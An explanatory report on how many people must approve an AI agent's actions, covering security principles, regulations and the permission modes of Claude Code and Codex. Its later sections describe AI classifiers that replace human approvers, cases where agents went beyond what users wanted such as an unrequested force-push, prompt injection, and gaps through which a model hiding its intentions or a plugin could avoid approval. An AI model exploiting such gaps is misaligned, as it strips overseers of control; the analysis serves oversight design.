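# How many people must approve an AI agent's actions

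## What counts as a human approval, and why require more than one?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools to carry out a task. Agents now change code, place trades and buy goods. Organisations have long required a second person to approve some of these actions. For example, a colleague reads new code, or a manager signs a purchase order before payment. With an agent, it is harder to tell how many people are involved between a request and its result, because one person can start a long chain of actions and then stop watching.

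Suppose Ana, a programmer, tells an agent to fix an invoice page that keeps crashing. The agent searches the code, edits two files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the main code. Ben, a colleague, reads the change and approves it. The change merges, the company's servers install it automatically, and customers are using it a few minutes later.

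The model inside an agent acts only by producing text, some of which consists of tool calls, each requesting a single action such as running a command or sending an order. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffolding, checks each tool call against the permission settings, then carries it out, refuses it or holds it until a person answers. The harness returns the result to the model, which requests the next action. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) divides the harness into eight layers, one of which determines when a proposed action may become an external one. Commercial products also separate the harness from the model. Anthropic, for example, describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent repeatedly gathers context, acts and checks the results,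 so Ana's one sentence can easily lead to dozens of tool calls.

Most of those calls affect only Ana, who can discard an edited file on her own machine. The point of effect is the moment an action changes something outside the agent's workspace. Here that is the merge; for a trade it is the filled order, and for a purchase it is the payment. A reviewer can stop the action before that point, but afterwards can only find it and perhaps undo it.

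### Two ways of counting people

A per-action approval is a person's agreement to one specific action, given after the action's content is final and before it takes effect. Ben's approval qualifies, but Ana's instruction does not, because the fix did not exist when she typed it.

Two numbers follow from this. The **per-action count** is the smallest number of distinct people who must give a per-action approval. **Minimum people** is the smallest number of distinct people who together can make the action happen, including whoever instructs the agent. The two differ even in simple cases:

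| Arrangement | Per-action count | Minimum people |
|---|---|---|
| Ana starts the agent, and it merges its own fix without stopping | 0 | 1 |
| The harness holds the merge until Ana confirms it | 1 | 1 |
| Ben must approve Ana's change | 1 | 2 |
| Ben and a third colleague must both approve Ana's change | 2 | 3 |

A confirmation prompt that Ana answers herself raises the per-action count but not minimum people. It gives her a chance to notice a mistake, but she can still approve anything she likes. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, describes a platform where researchers run coding agents on scientific workflows. At its "approve" level, the agent needs the user's confirmation for every workflow it submits, while at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. Switching from "approve" to "autopilot" lowers the per-action count for a submission from 1 to 0, but minimum people stays at 1,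 assuming that no other control applies.

The word "smallest" matters in both definitions because organisations often leave more than one route to the same result. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents pass messages to one another, assigns each protected action *x*, such as a payment, a family of signer sets, Q*ₓ*. Each set lists credential holders whose joint endorsement is enough to authorise *x*. The per-action count is the smallest number of distinct people in any of these sets. If a payment needs either Ana's and Ben's signatures together or the finance director's alone, the count is 1, even if the director rarely signs.

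Minimum people also takes into account who can change the rules. Saltzer and Schroeder's influential computer security tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), illustrates the difficulty with a user named O'Hara. To learn whether O'Hara can get at a certain file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can alter the list of people who have access, whether he can alter the list of people who can alter that list, and so on. If Ana can switch off the setting that makes her wait for Ben, minimum people is 1 even on days when she leaves it on. The later section "How can the number of people required be calculated?" gives a method for working this out in a real system.

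### Four distinctions behind the numbers

Approval requirements are meant to count people, but software recognises accounts. One person may hold two accounts, a thief may hold somebody else's, and an agent may act through its user's account or its own. If the agent opens the pull request under its own name and Ana approves it, the record shows an author and a different reviewer, as in the arrangement with Ben, but only one human took part. SLSA's *Source* requirements, part of a security standard for the software supply chain, address this by defining a "trusted person" as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, and by putting automation in a separate category. Two-party review under the standard requires two different trusted persons, either as uploader and reviewer or as two reviewers, so Ana's approval of her agent's pull request is not enough.

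A standing authorisation approves a class of actions in advance, rather than a particular action. *PegasusAI Studio* describes an agent that, even at the "approve" level, may edit files inside the user's workflow and data directories without asking. Somebody approved those edits before anyone knew what they would be, so that approval doesn't add to the per-action count. Writes elsewhere in the home directory always need confirmation, because an agent that could quietly edit its own configuration might also change its permissions.

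People often use "approval" for both permission to take a single action and standing permission. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, separate a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. Only confirmation that permits a sensitive operation is a per-action approval in the sense used here. If Ana clicks a button that lets the agent run all commands of a certain kind from now on, she has expanded a grant, even though the button appeared during a single action.

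An approval can also stop being valid because something changes after it is given. If Ben approves a change on Monday and the agent adds a line on Tuesday, Wednesday's merge contains a line that Ben never saw. SLSA therefore applies its review requirement to the final revision, and treats an approval as valid for only one context, such as a particular branch of a repository. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with messages. If an assistant queues a report for delivery, and then the recipient's contact details change or someone withdraws the approval, the original approval no longer covers the delivery.

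What a rule requires can differ from what happens on a given day. If the rule requires only Ben's approval, the per-action count is 1 even if five colleagues read Ana's change out of curiosity. An administrator may also push an urgent fix past the rule, so a repository whose settings require one approval can contain a change with none. Both the requirement and the record are useful, but a log of past approvals cannot by itself establish how many were required.

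Finally, two people may not make two separate judgements. An independent approval comes from someone the requester does not control, who sees the action itself and judges it separately. Ben's approval isn't independent if Ana is his manager and expects a quick yes, or if he reads only the agent's summary of the change and never opens the code. Suppose Ana and Ben each overlook one serious fault in five. If their oversights are unrelated, one fault in twenty-five gets past both of them. If both rely on the same misleading summary, Ben may miss exactly the faults that Ana missed, and one in five would still get through, even though two people approved the change in both cases. The section "Do human approvals catch what they are meant to catch?" covers the evidence on how far real reviewers fall short of the one-in-twenty-five figure.

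### What the second person is for

In computing, the case for requiring a second person usually starts with separation of privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, and credited Roger Needham with making this observation in 1973. Once different parties hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

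That short list contains the main reasons for wanting Ben. He may catch an honest mistake. He is also an obstacle to anyone who has tricked Ana or stolen her password, and to Ana herself if she turns dishonest. But the principle doesn't require humans. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed the key holders to be "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so two programs that check each other would satisfy it with a per-action count of 0. Separation of privilege does not settle whether a second program can do a second person's job.

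In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney pointed out that military security was mostly about keeping secrets, whereas businesses worried more about fraud and error in their records. One remedy they took from bookkeeping was separation of duty, which means splitting an operation into parts and having a different person perform each. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises the payment. Someone who could do all four could order from a company that does not exist and pay it, and the books would still balance, but dividing the steps means they would need accomplices.

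The paper quickly prompted a workshop, held in October 1987 at Bentley College in Massachusetts. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* documents the meeting.

Separation of duties differs from a second signature. Two managers who sign the same form make the same judgement twice, whereas Clark and Wilson's clerks each vouch for a different fact. Only the warehouse clerk, for example, knows whether a box arrived. The division doesn't have to be permanent. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, so long as she never issues a cheque for a voucher she prepared. Ana and Ben can likewise review each other's work all year. The rule has to prevent one person from filling both roles for the same change, which requires software that tracks each change as well as job titles.

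The armed forces have their own version, the two-person rule, for weapons that no individual should be able to use or tamper with alone. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes a simple form of it. The Titan II missile would launch only if two keys were turned at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Software has to rely on account settings to require a second person, and these are a weaker safeguard than distance because one person can log in to two accounts.

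The written rules require more than the presence of two people. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) set up "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. A violation occurs as soon as a lone individual has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if no tampering takes place. Each member of the pair must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act". Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team, and the guard who controls entry to the zone may not pair up with somebody inside it. Together, these conditions come close to requiring an independent judgement from each person.

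The stated aim has become more modest. In 2013 it was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" an incorrect act. The instruction that replaced the 2013 version, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for one. This claim is more defensible, and it also suits Ben's role. His review lowers the odds of a bad change and gives the company a second witness to it, but it guarantees nothing.

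Ordinary office software now offers this safeguard too. Google's *Multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2024) announced a feature that holds certain changes by one administrator until another approves them, chiefly to prevent unauthorised or accidental changes. It also lists the benefit that senior administrators learn what their colleagues are attempting. This benefit has little to do with error or theft. Requiring a second person spreads authority, so that no single administrator can quietly reshape the system, and spreads responsibility for the result. The requirement doesn't imply distrust of any one employee. Google's engineers argue in their security guidance for limiting the power even of trusted staff, since people mistype commands and fall for phishing emails.

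### What it costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. IT Brew's *Google offers multi-party approval option for vault-like admin actions* (2024) describes slowing down far-reaching decisions as part of the feature's purpose. That is reasonable when the decision is to disable a company's login protection, but less so when a page is down and customers are waiting. A required approver can also block an action by refusing or by being on holiday. Even the Air Force lets its personnel depart from the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. The exception is sensible, but it means the required number of approvers applies only under stated conditions.

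Approval also costs money, mostly for people's time. Liu notes that an institution can add two-person approval without modifying the core of the agent by using hooks, small programs that the harness runs before or after a tool call. This makes the approval step cheap to build, but it still needs qualified reviewers. If a proper review takes Ben ten minutes and his team's agents open fifty pull requests a day, reviewing them all takes more than eight hours, which is his whole working day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that oversight depends on a reviewer who can understand an agent's decisions and keep up with their pace and volume. Adding agents makes both harder. The company can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down, let Ben skim, or stop asking him about some classes of change. Skimming keeps the count at one approval per action but weakens the judgement behind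 it, while no longer asking him reduces the count to zero for those changes.

The last drawback is harder to measure. When two people share responsibility, each can leave it to the other. Ana runs fewer tests because Ben will look at the change anyway, and Ben looks less closely because he assumes Ana tested it. If both reason this way, the pair may do worse than Ana would have done if she alone were responsible. The Air Force addresses this by giving each member of the team the whole duty. Whoever sees an incorrect procedure must act at once to stop it and must report it, whatever the other person does. A company could write the same duty into Ben's job, but it would also have to give him the time to carry it out and the authority to refuse Ana's change.

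## Which laws and standards require a second person?

Ana's company may have Ben review her code because that seems prudent, but whether it must do so depends on the rules that apply to it. Most of these rules predate AI agents. They use words such as "individuals", "parties", "roles" or "management", which could hardly have meant anything but people at the time. Now that an agent can review code or check an invoice, a company that wants to save Ben's time has a reason to check whether the wording lets an agent do his review.

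The EU's AI Act, the US government's catalogue of security controls and the SLSA standard each contain a requirement for two people. The payment-card industry's security standard can require three, but only if people do the reviewing. US law on financial reporting sets no number, although it is a common reason for second signatures in large companies. A later section covers further rules for securities firms.

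### Rules that name two people

The most explicit wording on requiring a second person is in Article 14(5) of the AI Act, which covers remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The usual case is a camera that matches the faces of passers-by against a watch list. The definition excludes a phone that checks whether its owner is holding it.

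Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight*, a compliance guide, reproduces the article's central requirement that the organisation using the system may not act on a match until "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company, so software cannot count as either of them. The per-action count is 2, and the minimum number of people is also 2 because Recital 73 of the Act allows the system's operator to be one of the pair. "Separately" implies that each person must check the match, so a colleague's countersignature alone would not be enough. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the results.

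The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. That judgement must be made by a legislature rather than by a police force, and a national legislature can make it for every force in the country.

The requirement also does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. Even then, Article 14(5) will not cover Ana's merge, a trade or a purchase. It does show that legislators can specify both the number of approvers and that they must be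 human.

Dual authorisation, control AC-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, covers actions closer to those that agents take. It requires "two authorized individuals" to approve any privileged commands or other actions that the organisation lists, such as deleting backups. US federal agencies choose their safeguards from this catalogue, as do many private companies. NIST does not include dual authorisation in its default sets for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so it applies only if an organisation adds it.

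The surrounding text suggests that "individuals" means humans. The parent control, AC-3, covers "users or processes acting on behalf of users", so the drafters had a phrase for software and did not use it for the two approvers. NIST also gives insider threats as the reason for the control and suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion, advice that fits people much better than programs. However, the phrase "two authorized individuals" appears only in the explanatory discussion, while the control statement itself requires "dual authorization". An organisation could therefore make a weak argument that a program counts as one of the two.

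NIST's dual-authorisation control, AC-3(2), doesn't bar the requester from being one of the approvers. If Ana's agent proposes to delete a backup, Ana and Ben could approve it between them, for a per-action count of 2 and a minimum of two people. Under NIST's companion assessment guide, SP 800-53A, assessors can check the list of commands that need dual authorisation, check the system's settings and test the mechanism. The control catalogue dates from 2020, and the changes NIST lists for its August 2025 release don't alter the wording of AC-3(2) or of AC-5, the separation-of-duties control.

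SLSA, the software supply-chain standard, requires two-party review at Level 4, the highest level of its Source Track. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) published as a release candidate in November 2025, introduced the track. Adoption is voluntary unless a customer requires it. Level 4 covers every change to a protected branch, which is a version of the code on which the organisation enforces rules. Both parties must be "trusted persons", and therefore human. If Ana uploads the agent's work as her own, she counts as one party and Ben's approval is enough. If the agent uploads it under a separate account, two people must review it, and Ana can be one of them.

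SLSA does not let software act as the second person, but it does let an organisation grant a "trusted robot" a perpetual exception, so that the robot can merge changes that two people have not reviewed. Its examples are Dependabot, a tool that updates outside packages, and bots that move code between repositories. The per-action count for such a robot is 0. By definition, no one can influence a trusted robot's identity or codebase unilaterally. It is unclear whether Ana's agent could qualify. Her prompt is not part of its codebase, so on a literal reading an agent with locked-down code might qualify. But Ana could then steer unreviewed changes into the product on her own, which Level 4 is meant to prevent.

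The evidence for Level 4 is unusually good because the hosting platform must create a tamper-resistant record with each update, showing who made the change and which controls were in force. If an administrator switches review off, any change merged while it is off breaks the record of continuous enforcement, which must then start again from a later revision. A lone administrator can still push a change through, but cannot honestly claim that two-party review was unbroken.

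### Payment cards: one number for people, another for software

Businesses that handle card data must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Version 4.0.1 was still current when the Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited feedback on it between June and July 2026. Requirement 6.2.3 covers software that a company writes or commissions for its own use. A person or a tool must review this software for vulnerabilities before release.

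If people do the review, Requirement 6.2.3.1 calls for a reviewer who knows secure coding and is not the author, and management must approve the change before release. "Management" can be anyone formally accountable for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. For example, Ana writes a change, Ben reviews it and a release manager approves it. The per-action count is 2 and the minimum number of people is 3, one more than under SLSA. The standard does not define authorship with agents in mind. If an agent counts as the "originating code author", Ana could review its code herself, and two people would be enough.

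These conditions apply only if the code review is manual, and a note to Requirement 6.2.3 also allows automated review or a combination of the two. If a company replaces Ben with an automated reviewer, the rule about independent reviewers no longer applies, and the number of people who must approve the code under the code-review requirement drops from two to none. A separate requirement on change control, 6.5.1, still calls for documented approval by "authorized parties", without setting a number.

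SecurityMetrics' *Code Reviews*, a guide that the security firm updated in November 2026, is stricter. It says code needs review "manually or automatically, by someone other than the original author", which would extend the independence condition to automated review. However, the guide cites Requirement 6.3.2, which in the current version of PCI DSS covers keeping an inventory of software. The previous version put manual and automated review under one requirement, which probably explains the difference. The current text favours the looser reading, though a cautious company may still prefer the stricter one. Neither the guide nor the standard addresses the case where the same AI model writes and reviews the code.

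A small company can also reduce the number of people it needs. Requirement 6.5.4 separates the roles of people who work on test systems from those of people who work on live ones. According to the accompanying guidance, two people would then need to collude to hide something. Where staff are few, one person may hold both roles if extra procedures provide accountability. The Council's example is a developer who uses a separate account for each environment.

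Assessors examine the records of actual changes and interview staff. Companies may also choose a "customized approach", meeting a requirement's stated objective by other means. For manual review, the objective is a process that nobody can bypass and that finds vulnerabilities effectively, and it does not specify a number of people.

### Rules that leave the number open

NIST's separation-of-duties control, AC-5, is much more common than dual authorisation. STIGViewer's *Separation of Duties* lists it among the defaults for moderate- and high-impact systems. An organisation must identify which duties need separating, write them down and set up access to match. NIST suggests, for example, that the staff who manage access controls should not also manage the audit function, but the organisation decides which duties to separate and among how many people. The discussion refers to "different individuals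 or roles", and one person can hold two roles. An assessor would compare the written list with each account's permissions.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of companies that report to US securities regulators to assess each year whether their internal control over financial reporting is effective. Larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion. Internal control means the procedures that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable and that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. The Act does not specify how many people must approve a payment.

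A 1977 provision requires controls that keep transactions in line with management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation is a standing one, so if a company's policy lets an agent pay any invoice under $5,000 that matches a purchase order, the payments could satisfy this wording without anyone approving them individually. Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires both the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certification of each quarterly and annual report. However, they certify the report as a whole, and one person who holds both offices can sign as both.

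These rules set no minimum because they describe a result and leave the method to the company. The 1977 law defines reasonable assurance as what "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". A prudent official might meet that standard with a second signature, a spending cap, daily account reconciliation, or a combination of these. If any of these can be enough, the law cannot be read as requiring a second signature.

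Article 14 of the AI Act sets a general duty of human oversight: people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, in proportion to its risks, and to stop it. One employee who watches a thousand actions and can stop the system might meet that duty without approving any of them. The requirement that two people confirm each biometric match is separate, in paragraph 5.

A fixed number of approvers would not suit every company. A firm with three employees cannot divide its work as a bank does, and under AS 2201, the US auditing standard for internal control, smaller companies may use alternative controls. A fixed number can also lead a large company to collect signatures from people who do not read what they sign. Even without a fixed number, an auditor who finds that one clerk can both create a supplier and pay it may well report a serious weakness, depending on what other controls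 exist. But there is no set minimum that a company breaches when it goes from two approvers to one, and later to none.

### Can an AI reviewer be the second party?

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, published in September 2025, state that an AI system should not provide "management-level authorization or approvals" because it cannot accept responsibility. It also should not control the whole path from writing code to deploying it without a human in the loop. It may write, test and deploy software within those limits, and it may supply information to the person who decides.

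According to the Council, the human approval may range from a blanket approval to a specific one for each system that an AI tool patches, depending on the risk. A blanket approval keeps a human responsible but leaves the number of approvals per action at 0. The Council also accepts that an AI system may act before any approval to contain an attack in progress, for instance by isolating part of a network. The Council's principles are guidance and do not change the PCI DSS clause that permits automated review.

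The argument from responsibility is persuasive for the release manager, whose signature makes a particular person answerable for the release. It is less persuasive for Ben, whose main task is to find faults. A code scanner can't be held responsible either, and PCI DSS has long allowed scanners to do that work. The PCI Security Standards Council divides its own assessors' work in a similar way. Its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments Guidelines* (2025) let AI review documents and prepare work papers, but leave final compliance decisions to people.

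SLSA is stricter than Saltzer and Schroeder's principle because it requires human reviewers, while the principle would allow two separate programs to hold the two keys. They differ partly because they serve different purposes. An AI reviewer may be a good choice for catching mistakes, but it cannot replace a person who might refuse to take part in wrongdoing or who can be disciplined.

NIST has not yet settled whether an AI agent's actions require a second person's approval. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project, whose name included "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, will adapt the existing controls to AI. The project's page lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed topics but has an outline only for predictive AI.

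AS 2201 directs financial auditors to test whether the person who performs a control has the authority and competence to do so. For a fully automated control, it lets them rely partly on earlier tests if the program has not changed. An AI reviewer fits neither case well because it is not a person with authority and, as the PCI Security Standards Council warns, an AI system may give different outputs for the same input. An auditor who relied on last year's test of an AI reviewer would be assuming that it behaves consistently, which may not be true.

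The table lists the rules that set a number first. It assumes that Ana instructs the agent and that no exemption applies.

| Rule | Action covered | Per-action count / minimum people | Who may not be the second party | Could software be the second party? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5), from December 2027 | Acting on a remote biometric match | 2 / 2 | Anyone without the competence, training and authority | No | Logs that identify the verifiers |
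| NIST AC-3(2) | Commands and actions the organisation lists | 2 / 2 | Anyone without authorisation | Probably not | List of actions, settings, test of the mechanism |
| SLSA Level 4 | Changes to protected branches | 1 / 2 if Ana uploads; 2 / 2 if the agent does | The same person twice; anyone who is not a trusted person | No, but a trusted robot may be exempt | Tamper-resistant record of each update |
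| PCI DSS, manual review | Release of a company's own software | 2 / 3, or 2 / 2 if the agent counts as author | The author; the approving manager must also differ from the reviewer | No | Change records and interviews |
| PCI DSS, automated review | Release of a company's own software | No number | No exclusion in the code-review rule | Yes, for the review; the Council advises against AI management approval | Change records and documented approval |
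| NIST AC-5 | Duties the organisation chooses to separate | No number | Whoever holds the conflicting duty | Not settled | Written list of duties, account permissions |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 404 | Controls behind the financial accounts | No number | No general exclusion | Automated controls can count; AI approval is not settled | Inquiry, observation, documents, repeating the control |
| AI Act, Article 14, general duty | Use of high-risk AI systems | No number | No exclusion | Not as the human overseer | Design documents, named overseers |

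## How many people approve what a coding agent does on a developer's computer?

Most rules that require a second person apply once work leaves the developer's computer, at a merge, a release or a payment. While Ana's agent is still working on her machine, the usual human control is the permission prompt, a question on her screen about whether a particular tool call may go ahead. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released software that can answer these prompts for her. Anthropic's Claude Code now does this by default, so the per-action count for most commands has fallen from 1 to 0. The minimum number of people is still 1, because the person who answered the prompts had also set the task.

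### From tool call to execution

Suppose the agent has edited the invoice page and its next tool call is a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system to do something. It might run the tests, install a package or delete a folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code handles the command roughly as follows:

1. The harness compares the command with the permission rules in Ana's settings and her company's. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets it run.
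2. If no rule matches, the permission mode decides. In Manual mode, the harness shows Ana the command and waits. In auto mode, it lets the agent read files and edit those in Ana's working folder, and sends most other actions to a second AI model, the classifier.
3. If the answer is yes, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the agent's model. If the answer is no, the model learns of the refusal and can try something else.

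An allow rule is a standing authorisation, and how much it permits depends on how Ana words it. A rule for `npm test` covers one test command, while a rule for every command that starts with `python` lets the agent do nearly anything, because it can run any Python program.

In auto mode, Claude Code sends writes to its own settings folder to the classifier even when an allow rule matches. In a sandbox, the operating system limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. This safeguard is separate from the prompt that controls whether a command runs, and it limits the damage a command can do once it is running.

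Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. The counts below assume that no ask, allow or deny rule applies, except in "don't ask" mode, which depends on such rules.

| Claude Code mode | What runs without a prompt | Per-action count for a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | 1 |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands | 1 for most, 0 for common file commands |
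| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the classifier allows | 0 if the classifier is available |
| Auto | Nearly everything, subject to the classifier | 0 |
| Don't ask | Reading and whatever the rules already allow; the rest is refused | 0 |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no classifier | 0 |

A count of 0 can therefore describe either a tightly restricted agent or an almost unrestricted one. In "don't ask" mode, an agent may be able to run only a single test command. Plan mode ends with a human decision, but Ana approves a proposal before the edits exist, so she isn't approving each edit individually. One of the options for approving the plan also switches the session to auto mode.

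*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as of April 2026. In Default mode, Codex may read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, all in a sandbox without network access. The user must approve anything beyond that, even fetching a web page. Full Access removes the sandbox and the approval requests. Auto-review keeps the sandbox, but a separate agent decides in place of the user whether to approve requests to leave it.

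Codex's Default mode asks for approval closer to the point where a command can affect something outside the workspace than Claude Code's Manual mode does. A command that cannot reach the network or files outside the folder can do little harm beyond the workspace, so running it without approval adds little risk.

GitHub's Copilot also has permission prompts in its command-line tool and in the VS Code editor, and a setting nicknamed "yolo mode" skips them. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced in June that an enterprise administrator could forbid that setting for everyone on the company's licences.

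### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code used to ask the developer to approve each file write and shell command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) announced auto mode, which removes these prompts, as a research preview. It came first to Team plans, where an administrator had to approve it. The developer then had to enable it with a command-line option, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

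Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Keeping the approval prompts on these plans therefore required a deliberate choice. Enterprise, API and cloud-provider customers still had to opt in to auto mode, which gave administrators time to review the change.

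That exception ended on 28 September, when Anthropic made auto the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, according to its changelog. On 22 October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and said it would email Enterprise administrators before their organisations followed. Enterprise customers using Claude Code in the terminal or VS Code have started without prompts since the September release, unless their settings say otherwise, although the October update read alone suggests that they still start with prompts.

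Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, although their developers can switch modes. It also starts in Manual mode in non-interactive runs, where a script starts the agent and nobody is at the screen. In those runs, Claude Code blocks any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program has approved it.

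On 29 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for non-interactive runs that used third-party providers or had telemetry switched off. On 16 October, it returned the default for these runs to Manual mode. Because the default can change without anyone at a company using the agent changing a setting, any record of how many people approve the agent's actions should include the software version.

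Administrators can choose the starting mode for a whole organisation, but that alone does not guarantee an approval prompt. Ana can switch to auto mode with a keystroke, without confirming the change. To prevent this, an administrator must disable auto mode and, separately, the bypass mode. Ana could still write herself a broad allow rule unless the company also allows only its own permission rules.

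According to Anthropic's documentation, a settings file stored with a shared project's code can start a developer's sessions in Manual mode but not in auto or bypass mode. A stranger's repository therefore cannot use its starting-mode setting to turn off the developer's approval prompts.

### What the classifier checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as "a substitute for a human approver". In the version it covers, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for its own action. It also doesn't receive the results of the tool calls, so hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly.

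The first version of the classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter answered yes or no and leaned towards blocking, and then the classifier reasoned at more length about whatever the filter had flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff, the second stage cut the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the two stages together missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, while the filter alone missed 6.6%.

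The estimate is rough because it rests on 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it treated a user's general request to "clean up the PR" as approval for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic has since changed the underlying model and strengthened the checks, so the 17% figure may no longer hold.

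By default, the current classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and merging a pull request that no human has approved. It also blocks the agent from approving its own pull request. But it allows pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, including the default branch, which usually holds the main code. The earlier version blocked direct pushes to the main branch. Unless the repository has its own protection, an agent can now put code there without anyone approving the push.

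Ana can lift many of the blocks by giving permission in the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, she must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough unless she also names the branch. Her permission covers one action unless she makes it a standing permission. If she gives it after seeing the blocked command, it is a full per-action approval.

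She can also tell the agent not to push, and the classifier will then block pushes that it would otherwise allow. This is less secure than a deny rule, because the classifier finds her instruction by rereading the conversation, and the harness may remove that message when it shortens a long conversation to save space.

### When a person is asked again

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. Auto mode resumes once Ana approves the pending action. Users cannot change either threshold. A non-interactive run has nobody to ask, so the harness refuses the action and the agent continues with other work.

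This fallback is useful when an agent keeps trying to do something the classifier blocks, or when the classifier blocks routine work because it misinterprets the company's systems. It doesn't catch dangerous actions that the classifier misses, because allowed actions don't count towards either threshold.

Ana can keep a prompt for selected commands in auto mode. An ask rule for `git push`, the command that sends code to a shared repository, should stop the agent each time, so that one person again approves each push. However, the rule matches the text of the command. Anthropic warns that in Code Mode, where the agent writes a program that makes tool calls, it can run commands in forms that the rules don't match.

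A more serious gap opened on 9 November. Since October, Claude Code has supported "mods", plugins that can alter its deeper behaviour and that the agent can write itself. According to Anthropic's November changelog, in auto mode these mods now turn on without asking, and their tool calls don't prompt the user even when the user's own ask rules cover them. Deny rules and organisation policy still apply, and the classifier reviews the writing of the mod's files. But a mod can now run `git push` without asking Ana, even if her settings list an ask rule for it. Anyone who counts the required approvals from her settings file would get 1 for that push, when the actual number is 0.

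### Codex's separate reviewer

Auto-review in Codex works on the same principle but covers fewer actions. When Codex requests permission to act outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent approves or denies the request based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect. OpenAI separates the roles because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which gives it a reason to treat a boundary as an obstacle.

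Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user in Default mode. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so a person answered three questions instead of 720. As with Claude Code, the per-action count of human approvers for leaving the sandbox is 0, because most such actions need no human answer.

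In OpenAI's tests on artificial examples, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. A model hiding its intentions could send a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

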